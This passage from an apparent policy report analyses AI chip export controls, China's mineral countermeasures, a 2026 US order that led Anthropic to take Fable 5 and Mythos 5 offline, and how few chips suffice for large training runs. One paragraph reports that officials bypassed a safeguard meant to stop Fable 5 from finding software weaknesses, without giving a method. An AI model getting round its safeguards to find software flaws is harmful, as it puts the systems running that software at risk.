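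A week later, China instead extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on the October 2025 controls until 10 January (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Exporters still need licences, and a ban on sales to the American military remains in force, as analyst Bonnie Glaser notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Because these extensions are short, China can restore the restrictions by letting the suspensions lapse.

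China's mineral controls probably limited how far the United States was willing to go in 2025. Their effect should weaken as other countries open refineries, but that takes years. Before acting against China, a coalition would need mineral stockpiles and an agreement to share them, because China could aim its restrictions at whichever member depended most on Chinese minerals.

Chip controls may also hinder talks on safety. American and Chinese officials were due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety in the same week, and the new rule threatened to overshadow it. Because the American controls are meant to preserve a lead rather than make AI safer, China would have some reason to doubt a later coalition that said its embargo was about safety.

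### Withdrawing AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone and left its others running. An AP report in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

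The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details in the directive. The company understood that officials had found a way to bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from identifying weaknesses in software. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and disagreed that this justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*).

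The order was an export control rather than a sanction, because it responded to a feature of the models, not to any state's conduct. But it shows how quickly a government can deny AI services. A chip embargo leaves the target with the chips it has already bought, whereas a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers within hours.

The order was also very imprecise. Anthropic shut out Americans too, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Blocking one country's internet addresses and payment cards would be easier, but users could disguise their location or buy access through a company in another country. A coalition would need AI companies to verify business customers and their owners, much as banks do.

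Allies lost access along with rivals. If middle powers sanctioned the United States, it could retaliate by cutting off their access too. Their companies and ministries increasingly depend on American models, while the United States depends much less on theirs.

### How few chips are enough

Suppose an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

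| Chips | Operations in 90 days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 10^24 | The ceiling on training in the MIRI draft |
| 750 | 2.3 × 10^24 | The American threshold for renting to Chinese companies |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | The H200s that several Chinese internet companies each obtained |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | About 300 times the MIRI ceiling |

The 320 chips would fit into 40 ordinary servers in a single room. If the owner had a year instead of 90 days, they would need about 80 chips.

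If a country tried to buy a million chips and a coalition stopped 99 per cent of them, the remaining 10,000 could still carry out 31 training runs of 10^24 operations at the same time, each taking 90 days. To prevent even one such run, the coalition would have to stop about 99.97 per cent. If smugglers did bring 140,000 chips into China in 2024, that was enough for more than 400 such runs at once.

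An embargo therefore cannot enforce a ban on every run above 10^24 operations. The coalition would also need inspectors inside the country, and a government that rejected the ban would probably refuse to admit them. For this reason, Scher's group relies on locating and monitoring chips as well as on export controls. Failure to enforce the ban would not be immediately disastrous, since companies have already trained many models above that level, but the danger would grow as algorithms improved.

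A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce at first. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, so the coalition could miss 3 per cent of the million chips and still prevent it. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after four years a developer could match that run's result with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which would need only about 400 chips for 90 days.

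Leakage matters less if the coalition only wants to slow the target. A country with 100,000 chips has a tenth of the computing power of a rival with a million. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model by about two-thirds each year, the country would need about two years to match what the rival can train today, or about four years if it had only 10,000 chips. This assumes that it learns the new methods as quickly as everyone else.

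By the same rough calculation, if the November rule cut off all of China's rented computing power, which is 24 per cent of its total, about three months of improvement in algorithms would make up the loss. The effect would be much larger for a developer that had done most of its training abroad, and smaller if the exemptions and unlinked data centres let much of the renting continue.

### Whether there is time

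Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions rarely work that quickly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce President Biden's worldwide licensing rule, and took eighteen months to replace it. Chinese companies rented chips abroad throughout that period.

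Sanctions meant to make a government change its policy would take even longer to work. The target would have to feel the loss, believe the coalition would last, and negotiate. If its leaders expected to build a decisive technology within a year or two, they might see the sanctions as a reason to hurry.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave even less time. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. Nobody can recall a model after people have copied it, and running or adapting one takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch. If the lag is still that short, withdrawing a closed model deprives the target state of its abilities only until a similar open model appears. A chip embargo could still limit how many copies the state can run at once, which would matter for uses such as automated research.

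Supporters of early controls reply that the effects accumulate. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that the 2022 restrictions now look "prescient". American technology companies have spent the four years since then buying advanced chips and building data centres, and Miller considers their privileged access to chips an important reason for their lead. If two countries start with equal computing power, and one doubles its supply every year while the other increases its supply by half, the first will have about three times as much after four years. Denying lithography machines has the longest effect, because it prevents the production of all the chips those machines would have made in later years.

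The argument is sound for a country trying to stay ahead, though American companies would probably have spent heavily on AI even without the controls. It is weaker for a coalition that wants to stop dangerous training. If its members halted their own progress, the gap would stop growing, and the target could still reach a fixed level of capability later. Controls also encourage the target to develop replacements. SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent after Washington announced the November rule, and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China wants to stop depending on the United States within two to three years. The prototype in Shenzhen suggests that replacing the most advanced machines will take longer.
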